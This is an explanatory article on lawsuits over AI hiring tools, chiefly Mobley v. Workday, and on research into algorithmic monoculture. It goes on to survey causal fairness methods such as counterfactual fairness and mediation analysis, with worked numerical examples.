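Mobley first complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, which dismissed his charge in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He had no direct evidence that software had rejected him. He inferred it because rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, HR Dive reports.

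The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put the 2024 total at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), in which the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 summarizes a Reuters report. These figures imply that an average application had about a 7.6% chance of an offer. If 100 applications each had that chance independently, the chance of all of them failing would be about 4 in 10,000.

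Bad luck could still explain the rejections, even though it seems unlikely. Among a million people who each sent 100 applications, nearly 400 would be rejected every time by chance, and those people are the most likely to sue. Applicants also differ in qualifications and in how competitive their chosen jobs are. A run of rejections is a good reason to examine the software, but it can't show a gap between groups.

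### A vendor as the employer's agent

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected part of that defence. She ruled that Workday could be the employers' "agent" if they had delegated to it the job of advancing and rejecting applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She also ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

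Lin reasoned that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable. Workday's position is different if, as Mobley alleges, its software recommends some candidates and rejects others. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the disparate impact claim. The EEOC had supported Mobley at this stage, citing AI guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

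In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, a joint lawsuit that covers only people who opt in. Under the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), these applicants qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

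One tool at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this isn't a recommendation, so nobody could belong to the collective. Judge Lin answered that a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend, and left the parties to negotiate over the scores in between.

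Workday also objected that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period covered. Lin did not think the number of people allegedly discriminated against was a reason to block the lawsuit. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

At this stage, Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations. To win, the plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity by age. If they only want the court to stop the practice, they need not show that they would have got the jobs, because the legal injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Claims for money may require more proof.

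### Colleges, dates and gaps in employment

Workday told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That doesn't answer the plaintiffs' main point, because a qualification can also be a proxy for a protected trait. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, and the language models in Karvonen and Marks's tests favoured Morehouse alumni. Their result supports the claim that software can infer race from a college, but not that Workday's tools penalise applicants for it.

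Graduation year and career length are the obvious features that can indicate age. Lin suggested using both as proxies for age to find people to notify about the lawsuit. Workday pointed out that some plaintiffs had left signs of their age off their applications. That would weaken those plaintiffs' claims, but it doesn't show how the tools treat applications that include dates.

The disability claim relies on less obvious features. Jill Hughes, a plaintiff who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that hiring algorithms can use "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026) gives employment gaps as another example. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells a similar case from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on algorithms. After repeated rejections, Kyle Behm learned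 that all the firms he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss Hughes's claim. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued Hughes lacked permission to add the new allegations, and Lin found that Hughes had it. This was narrower than the ruling on proxies that news reports described. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because that plaintiff lacked such permission. She also held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California.

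### Learning from past hires

The plaintiffs allege that such features get into the software because Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes this.

Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had this problem with its own recruiting tool. Its engineers trained models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to those of graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's résumés. The engineers neutralised particular terms, but they couldn't be sure that other terms wouldn't still put women at a disadvantage, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that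 its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Amazon's engineers found the features by looking inside their own models. Arshon Harper, a Black information technology worker, had no such access when he sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a Michigan federal court in August 2025. He had applied for about 150 jobs there and got one interview. He alleges that the company's screening software, supplied by iCIMS, used schools, employment history and postcodes as proxies for race.

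Harper sued the employer, Sirius XM, whereas Mobley sued the vendor, Workday. Sirius XM controls the records of everyone who applied to it, so Harper should have an easier time getting data to compare applicants by race, if applicants stated their race. But those records cover only one employer, and a case against Workday could reveal a pattern too weak to see at any single company, as the Ally investigation did across thousands of car dealers. Harper also claims intentional discrimination, which statistics on outcomes are rarely enough to prove.

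### The missing data

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the records they need. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, PYMNTS reports.

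The magistrate also ruled that Workday need not produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts make customers the owners of those records, so Workday doesn't legally control them. A year earlier, Lin had expected the records to be available because the same contracts allow Workday to open them under a court order. The plaintiffs may therefore have to ask hundreds of employers for the data one by one.

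In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Unlike the age collective, these classes would include people who never signed up. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the collective's 15,000 members. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and let each customer configure them, so there is no single system to judge. Lin will reportedly hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

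Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained in the case don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If that is right, it is the most serious weakness in the plaintiffs' case, though Workday's own objections contributed to it.

Workday also points out, less persuasively, that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether a feature makes rejection more likely for older people.

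The same division of employers could provide a much better test. Suppose employers with a feature switched on advance 10% of applicants under 40 and 6% of older ones, a ratio of 0.6. Employers without it advance 10% and 9%, a ratio of 0.9. The feature would be a likely cause of the difference, although employers that use it may also hire for different jobs. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would remove much of that doubt. An expert could also rerun stored applications with only the graduation year or college changed.

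The age claim could fail on the law before anyone runs such a test. Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) reports that the two sides disputed in April whether the federal appeals court in San Francisco should decide early if the federal age statute permits disparate impact claims by job applicants. Two other federal appeals courts, whose rulings don't bind that court, have held that the statute allows such claims by employees but not by outside applicants.

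### Four million applications through one vendor

One group of researchers did obtain decisions from deployed hiring software. It came from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants by how they play online games. The Mobley plaintiffs allege that Workday's Assessment Connector brought in pymetrics. Workday says the connector only links to other companies' tools.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play up to 16 games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics does not recommend applicants who score below 0.5, about 42% on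 average. The researchers treat this as a rejection because an average job drew 2,404 applications and few employers could read them all.

The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model. When the researchers pooled all the jobs, no racial group fell below the four-fifths guideline. They then examined each job separately and counted adverse impact only if the job's ratio fell below the guideline and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of jobs tested.

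| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all jobs pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Jobs with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those jobs | 25.9% | 14.7% |

Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap in one job when another job has a gap in the opposite direction. If a system recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for one job, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67. If it recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for another, the pooled rates are 50% and 55%, and the ratio is 0.91.

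This could be a problem for the Mobley plaintiffs. Lin let the collective go ahead on the basis that they could prove a net effect across all employers, even if some employers showed none. If Workday's tools behave like those of pymetrics, the net effect may look small, and the clear gaps may appear only within individual jobs. Workday argues that a case that has to be proved job by job shouldn't proceed as a group action.

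About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data didn't state their race, so the true number of affected jobs could be higher. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They didn't identify which features of applicants' gameplay produced the gaps.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Some of the same researchers had predicted in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that hiring systems with shared components would reject the same people more often. They were able to check this with the pymetrics data. Of the people who applied to four jobs, 10% were recommended for none. If each job had independently turned away 42% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Of the people who applied to ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none.

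One reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone at many companies. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so an applicant who failed at one would automatically fail at the other. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But applicants who applied only to jobs like those they had actually chosen would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of getting a recommendation, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

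Some of this overlap would exist without a shared vendor, because separate employers also tend to agree about which applicants are weak. The researchers reply that rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented résumés looked independent from one employer to the next. That comparison is not very convincing, because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that used different vendors.

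### What audits disclose

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. These audits may not supply all the missing figures, because they must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by age or disability. An audit could therefore find no disparity in a tool that rejected most people over 40.

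The city also lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and its example calculation appears to merge all the data into one set of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues object that this hides the gaps they found in individual jobs. Employers also have considerable discretion to decide whether the law applies to them, and those that decide they aren't covered publish nothing.

In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that officials had misrouted complaints and reviewed the published audits superficially. The comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies and identified at least 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for repeat violations, but they deter little if nobody looks for violations. The city has agreed to most of the recommended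 changes.

States have added rules while the federal government has withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The law also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, and is one of the few to name an unlisted feature like those in Harper's complaint.

Connecticut's law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, addresses who is responsible. Since 1 October, employers there cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on an automated tool. This matters when vendors say their customers make the decisions and customers can blame the vendor's software. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing but doesn't have to. An employer that wants credit for testing would presumably have to disclose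 some of it, which may be difficult if the vendor keeps its results privileged, as Workday did.

From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also disclose a tool's trade name, its purpose, the categories of data it uses and how it assesses people. Applicants would then know which product had scored them, something Mobley had to guess from the timing of his rejections.

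## Counterfactual fairness: would the answer change if the group did?

An applicant like Derek Mobley can know which product scored his application without knowing whether the score would have been higher if he had been white or younger. A test with randomised names answers part of this question, but it leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. Someone of a different race might also have gone to a different school and got different test scores. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a criterion that accounts for these effects. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership affects changed to match.

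### Causal graphs

To work out what else would change, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which others. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else:

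$$\text{race} \rightarrow \text{red car} \leftarrow \text{aggressive driving} \rightarrow \text{accidents}$$

If an insurer charges more for red cars, it will overcharge a racial group whose members tend to like red cars regardless of how they drive. Leaving race out of the model doesn't prevent this, because the overcharge comes from the car's colour. Adding race helps because the model can then learn that a red car is weaker evidence of aggressive driving in that group. Kusner and colleagues show that in a simple linear model this correction is exact, so the prediction depends only on aggressive driving.

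The same remedy fails under a slightly different causal graph. Suppose a city predicts arrests from where people live. Housing is segregated, so race affects neighbourhood, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. Because neighbourhood affects the outcome directly, a model that uses both race and neighbourhood still passes on the effect of race. So an analyst can't tell from a model's inputs alone whether it is counterfactually fair.

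### The definition and its three steps

Behind each graph is a set of equations that calculate every variable from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors, which nothing else in the model affects. Let $A$ be the protected attribute (unrelated to group A in the college-list example) and $U$ a person's background factors. Let $a$ be the person's actual group, $x$ their other recorded features, and $\hat{Y}_g$ the prediction they would get as a member of group $g$. In Kusner and colleagues' definition, slightly abbreviated, the prediction is counterfactually fair if

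$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$. The left side is the chance of getting prediction $y$ for a person with features $x$ in group $a$. The right side is the chance for the same person, with the same background factors, after a change of group to $a'$.

Suppose an employer's test score follows the equation

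$$\text{score} = 70 + U - 10A,$$

where $A$ is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The pass mark is 70, and an applicant with $A=1$ scores 65. The calculation has three steps.

1. Infer the background factor. Since 65 = 70 + U − 10, U is 5.
2. Change the protected attribute from 1 to 0.
3. Recompute everything it affects. The score becomes 70 + 5 − 0 = 75.

The applicant failed but would have passed as a member of the other group, so the decision isn't counterfactually fair. A paired test that changed only the group field would miss this, because the score would stay at 65. Likewise, an applicant with $A=0$ who scored 75 would have scored 65 and failed as a member of the disadvantaged group.

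Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, directly or through other variables. In this example, a fair rule has to depend on U alone, which the employer can calculate as score − 70 + 10A. If the employer passes everyone whose U is at least 0, the pass mark is 70 for people with $A=0$ and 60 for people with $A=1$. But the employer has to know each applicant's group to calculate U, and in the United States separate pass marks could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

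The criterion treats the college list differently than the proxy tests described earlier do. If belonging to group B affects where people go to college, a lender can't reject people for attending a college on list H, whether college itself matters for default (world one) or only group does (world two). But if home region explains both group and college, changing a person's group would leave their college the same, and the lender could use H freely even though the adverse impact ratio is 0.67. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds such a result wrong should consider protecting region as well. Silva, one of those colleagues, adds in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that choosing what to protect is a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

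### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues applied counterfactual fairness to survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influenced all three, so there was no recorded feature they could safely use.

The researchers assumed that each student has a hidden level of "knowledge", which affects college grades, LSAT score and first-year grades but is unrelated to race and sex. A statistical program estimated the level that best accounts for each student's results, given the student's race and sex. They then predicted first-year grades from this estimate alone.

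A second version made the stronger assumption that race and sex shift each result by a fixed amount. The researchers predicted LSAT scores and college grades from race and sex, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted results. If people of a student's race and sex averaged 150 on the LSAT and the student scored 155, the model would use the 5-point difference. Upstart made a similar adjustment when it compared minority-serving colleges with the average for their own group.

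| What the model used | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| LSAT, college grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| LSAT and college grades | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| LSAT and college grades, after removing the parts that race and sex predict | 0.918 |

The knowledge model's error was about 6% higher than that of the model with every feature. The table doesn't give the error from predicting the average grade for everyone, so it doesn't show how much of the useful information the fair models kept.

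The researchers also used the knowledge model to generate students and then changed their race. The full model's predictions shifted, and those of the model without race and sex shifted somewhat less. Changing the students' sex made little difference, because in the fitted model sex hardly affected LSAT scores or college grades.

This check assumes the knowledge model is correct, so it can't confirm it. Kusner and colleagues defend making such assumptions as normal in causal research and call the untestable parts of these models conjectures. The least plausible conjecture is that knowledge is unrelated to race. If some students went to worse schools because of their race, they may know less. The hidden variable would then have to mean something else, perhaps what they would have known after equal schooling.

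The survey also covers only people who got into law school. If admissions offices set a higher bar for one group, race and hidden ability would be related among students even if they were unrelated among applicants. Silva agrees that this kind of selection is a serious problem for causal models of fairness.

### Working without a causal graph

Drawing a causal graph for loan data means deciding whether race affects income, whether income affects savings, and so on for every feature. Few researchers have tried. *Towards Fair AI* (2025), a review of research on bias in credit decisions, analysed the 34 of 414 articles that met its criteria. None of the 34 put counterfactual fairness into practice, which the review takes as a sign of how hard it is to specify a full graph for credit data. At least one paper outside that sample, Rosenblatt and Witter's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic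 Parity* (2022), included a loan data set in its tests of counterfactual fairness.

One way to avoid needing a causal graph is to compare the applicant with a similar real person from the other group. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) matches each loan applicant to the person in the other group with the most similar financial features and the same recorded outcome. It then compares how much each feature contributed to the two predictions. A model might approve a man mainly for his credit score and a similar woman mainly for her employment history, and comparing approval rates wouldn't reveal this difference.

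One test of this used 1,000 German credit records, with gender as the protected attribute. Under an ordinary model, 68% of people got the same prediction as their match but for different reasons. Under three standard methods for making outcomes fairer, the share was about 90%. Training a model to treat matched pairs alike cut it to 17%, but the model's AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.693. In 2024 US mortgage data, the same training reduced the average difference in reasons, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.36–0.40 to 0.26. Some of the difference may not be unfair, because matched applicants are still different people, and even a model that treats both groups identically can weigh their details differently.

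The method makes two doubtful assumptions: that the financial features are a legitimate basis for comparison, and that the recorded outcome is a fair measure of creditworthiness. The financial features for the German data include age, which US lending law protects. Mortgage records show whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower would have repaid it, so matching on outcome can build past discrimination into the comparison. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that their matches are not causal counterfactuals. In the test-score example, they would match the applicant who scored 65 with someone from the other group who also scored 65, and because both fail, the comparison would show no difference between them.

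Another shortcut is to edit the applicant's record. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides the features in a hiring system into merit features and suspected proxies, which here include the protected attributes themselves. The audit sets every suspected proxy to the value for the favoured group, holds the merit features fixed, scores the applicant again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. This takes only two queries to the hiring system and no access to its workings.

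Barach had no real hiring system to test, so the main trial used a model that predicts who has a high income in the Adult census data. Sex, race and being over 40 counted as proxies, while education, weekly hours and type of employer counted as merit. In one case, an applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the reset, which turned a rejection into an acceptance. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would uncover 55% of such rejections, compared with 6% if reviewers picked people from disadvantaged groups. The method looks useful for deciding which files a person should read first, but it isn't independent evidence of discrimination, because the reset defines which rejections count as wrong.

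Accepting the outcome of every reset would raise the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below four-fifths. Barach explains that education and working hours are themselves related to sex and race. The reset changed 7.1% of decisions from acceptance to rejection and only 0.9% from rejection to acceptance, so the overall acceptance rate would fall from 12.8% to 6.6%. Most of the improvement in the ratio would therefore come from rejecting men, which is surprising because the reset is meant to treat everyone as a member of the favoured group.

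Barach's method assumes that someone has listed all the proxies and that group membership doesn't affect the merit features. In the earlier example, treating the test score as either merit or a proxy wouldn't produce the counterfactual score of 75. If it counted as merit, it would stay at 65. If it counted as a proxy, every applicant would get the same score, and the employer would lose whatever the test legitimately measured.

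### Different models that fit the same data

Even with a graph, the figure of 75 depends on an assumption that data can't confirm. The equation subtracts exactly 10 points for every member of the disadvantaged group. Membership might instead take 25 points from some people and none from others, with an average of 10.

In this example, everyone has two potential scores, one for each group they might have belonged to. Scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 for $A=0$ and 60 for $A=1$, and a standard deviation of 10 for both. The table shows what would have happened to an applicant who scored 65 with $A=1$ if they had belonged to the other group.

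| Correlation between a person's two potential scores | Expected score with A = 0 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 61% |
| 0 | 70 | 50% |

Nobody ever sees the scores one person would get in both groups, so all three rows fit the same data. Silva shows that even an experiment that assigned people to groups wouldn't distinguish the rows. All three also share the same graph, with a single arrow from group to score, so agreeing on the graph doesn't settle which row is right.

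Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this from the start. In a follow-up, they proposed looking for predictions that are approximately fair under several competing models at once. The 2018 survey *State of the Art in Fair ML* notes that this lets analysts proceed without knowing the exact causal model. The approach helps when experts disagree about a few plausible models, but each added model tends to rule out more predictions. Silva also favours reporting a range of possible counterfactuals, much as Kallus and colleagues recommend for racial gaps when race is unrecorded. For this applicant, the chance of passing would range from 50% to 100% if the correlation could be anything from 0 to 1.

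### Whether it is just equal approval rates

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the causal modeling adds little. A counterfactually fair prediction uses only background factors, which are unrelated to group, so predictions must have the same distribution in every group, a condition known as demographic parity. The test-score example fits this, since half of each group passes with pass marks of 70 and 60.

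They also argue the reverse, that a rule with equal approval rates across groups can easily be made to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The analyst treats the rule's own output as the hidden background factor. Because approval rates are equal, that factor is unrelated to group, and the prediction depends on nothing else, so the rule meets the definition.

Silva replies that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. In the table above, for example, pass marks of 70 and 60 give equal pass rates in all three rows but are counterfactually fair only in the first. In the last row, the applicant who scored 65 passes but would have had only a 50% chance of passing as a member of the other group. Rosenblatt and Witter's first argument doesn't always hold either. When home region explains both group and college, a lender can reject everyone on list H and be counterfactually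 fair, yet approve 90% of one group and 60% of the other.

Silva is right about the logic, but Rosenblatt and Witter tested how the causal method performs in practice. They compared three algorithms based on Kusner and colleagues' work with simple formulas, one of which rescales each group's results to the same average and spread. Two of the formulas did better on fairness, accuracy and speed, and always kept people in the same order within their group. The comparison was not entirely fair, since one of the three algorithms merely dropped race and sex, which Silva calls the opposite of the original proposal. Still, when an analyst assumes that group membership shifts everyone's score by a fixed amount, as in the second law school model, the causal method amounts to subtracting group averages, so the causal assumptions give a reason for the adjustment but hardly change the numbers.

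### Whether race can change on its own

The three steps assume that an analyst can change a person's protected attribute in a model. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race can't be treated this way. Researchers usually measure the effect of race by imagining people who are identical except for their race, but social practices help make race what it is. If being Black in the United States partly consists of being treated in certain ways by schools, employers and the police, an analyst can't remove all of that treatment and still isolate race for comparison.

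Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action. Measuring a causal effect can't establish discrimination on its own, because the judgment also requires a moral account of what people owe one another, given what race is.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that such claims are vague. They imagine Nora, a Latina applicant who earns $40,000 and is refused a mortgage that she would have got with an income of $60,000. If she weren't Latina but had the same income, she might still have been refused. But if she would also have grown up with better opportunities and earned $60,000, she would have got the loan. Which of these is right depends on which imagined world counts as most similar to the real one, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

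Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, holds constant only what the protected attribute doesn't affect. Kasirzadeh and Smart's description, in which everything else about a person stays constant, is therefore not quite right. Nora's income could change if the causal graph has an arrow from ethnicity to income. Kusner and colleagues' method makes the analyst choose a graph in advance, which settles what can change, but it doesn't show that the graph is correct.

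Kusner and colleagues treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. Silva more bluntly calls the claim that race is too complex to have effects an "old favorite zombie". These arguments answer the objection that race can't be manipulated, but Kohler-Hausmann makes a different objection, that race can't be separated from its effects.

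A common fallback is to study how decisions change when the decision-maker *perceives* a different race, as studies with randomised names do. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. They add that whether the two are equivalent matters a great deal, because such studies can establish or discredit claims in court.

These objections apply most strongly to exact statements about individuals, such as "this applicant would have scored 75", and much less to claims about one mechanism, such as "underfunded schools lower their students' scores". An analyst who can name the mechanism could replace race with school funding in the graph and ask what the applicant would have scored at a better-funded school. That question is still difficult, but it concerns something a government could change.

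### Policies that leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, question whether the criterion leads to good decisions even when the causal model is correct. They consider a college that wants a diverse class and students who graduate. They prove that admission rules built to satisfy the common causal definitions of fairness almost always produce fewer graduates and less diversity than some other rule the college could have chosen directly for those goals.

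Under one prominent definition, the college even has to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. The middle row of the earlier table helps explain why. There, a person with any given score might have had almost any other score as a member of the other group. To be counterfactually fair, their chance of admission must equal the average chance across all those possible scores. For the applicants with the highest chance of all, this means everyone in the other group must have that same chance, because an average can equal the highest value only if every value in it is equally high. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must have that chance too.

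In the top row, each person has exactly one counterfactual score, so the argument fails and the college can use pass marks of 70 and 60. A correlation that nobody can measure can therefore determine whether the criterion leads to a sensible rule or a lottery.

The "everyone" in "worse for everyone" also includes only people who judge an admissions policy by its results and who view both academic preparation and diversity favourably or neutrally. Someone who thinks a college owes each applicant a decision unaffected by race, whatever the results, might still prefer the fair rule. The better alternatives may also require the college to consider race openly, which could be illegal.

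Silva raises a related worry about lending. Suppose a business owner is more likely to default because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score would remove the effect of that prejudice from the prediction, but the customers would still stay away, and a loan might leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then spreading the remaining risk, which the lender and borrower would otherwise bear, through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks.

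## Splitting an approval gap into causal paths

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of group membership on a decision. A lender could object that some of these effects are legitimate. If members of one group have higher debts, and people with higher debts default more often, the lender has a reason to approve fewer of them. Causal mediation analysis divides a gap into parts, one for each path from group membership to the decision, so that people can judge each path separately. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applied this method to mortgage applications in New York State and attributed about a quarter of the racial gap in denials to a direct effect of race and the rest to differences in applicants' finances.

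### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a lender's probability of approving an applicant is

$$0.80 - 0.03A - 0.50D,$$

where $A$ is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and $D$ is the debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments. $D$ averages 0.30 when $A=0$ and 0.42 when $A=1$. The average approval rates are therefore 65% and 56%, a gap of 9 points.

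The direct effect is what happens when $A$ changes from 0 to 1 but debts stay at 0.30. Approval falls from 65% to 62%, or 3 points. The indirect effect is the further fall when debts rise to 0.42, from 62% to 56%, or 6 points. Debt is the mediator, the variable in the middle of the indirect path. In general, let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the decision about a person in group $a$ whose mediator has the value it would have had in group $a'$. The natural direct and indirect effects are the averages of

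$$Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0)) \quad\text{and}\quad Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)).$$

The direct effect addresses a question similar to one that courts ask, which is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) cites a 1996 US appeals court ruling on this question.

The split between direct and indirect effects can depend on whether group or debt is changed first. If the lender gives debt a weight of 0.60 for the disadvantaged group and 0.50 for everyone else, the gap is 13.2 points. Changing group first gives 6 points direct and 7.2 indirect, while changing debt first gives 7.2 direct and 6 indirect. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, average the two orders, which here gives 6.6 points for each effect.

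### Where the college list fits

The lender with the college list approved 90% of group A and 60% of group B without looking at group membership. If belonging to group B affects where people go to college, the causal graph is

$$\text{group} \rightarrow \text{college on H} \rightarrow \text{rejection}.$$

The whole 30-point gap is an indirect effect because the group's disadvantage affects approvals only through college. The split between direct and indirect effects is the same whether college itself predicts default or is only a proxy for group, because the split describes only approvals, not repayment.

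If the analyst's data don't include college, all 30 points appear as a direct effect, because "direct" only means "through none of the recorded mediators". A large direct effect could come from a lender that looks at race, or from one that uses a latent sensitive attribute the analyst didn't record. If phone type has no link to any protected attribute, no path runs from a protected attribute through phone type, so this analysis would never flag it.

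*Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) uses complaints to look for features that depend on a protected attribute when nobody has recorded the attribute or drawn the causal graph. Suppose college and postcode are correlated among applicants only because race affects both. If everyone who complains about a refusal is of the same race, the correlation should disappear among the complainants, which suggests that both features depend on something the complainants share. The method relies on the complaints coming from one group. It can also miss a pair of features if people complain because of both, since that creates a new correlation.

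### Confounders that group membership affects

Real applicants with high debts differ from other applicants in many ways. Savings, for example, help people keep their debts low and also reassure lenders. This makes savings a confounder, a variable that affects both the mediator (debt) and the decision. Researchers usually adjust for it by comparing people with similar savings. But group membership may affect savings too, and in that case the natural effects can't be calculated even if the data include savings, as Zhou and Wodtke (2025) explain in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*.

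Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of a disadvantaged group have savings. Everyone with savings has low debts, and everyone else has high debts. The lender requires both savings and low debts, so it approves 80% of the first group and 40% of the disadvantaged group. To find the natural direct effect, the analyst has to imagine members of the disadvantaged group with their actual savings but the debts they would have had in the other group.

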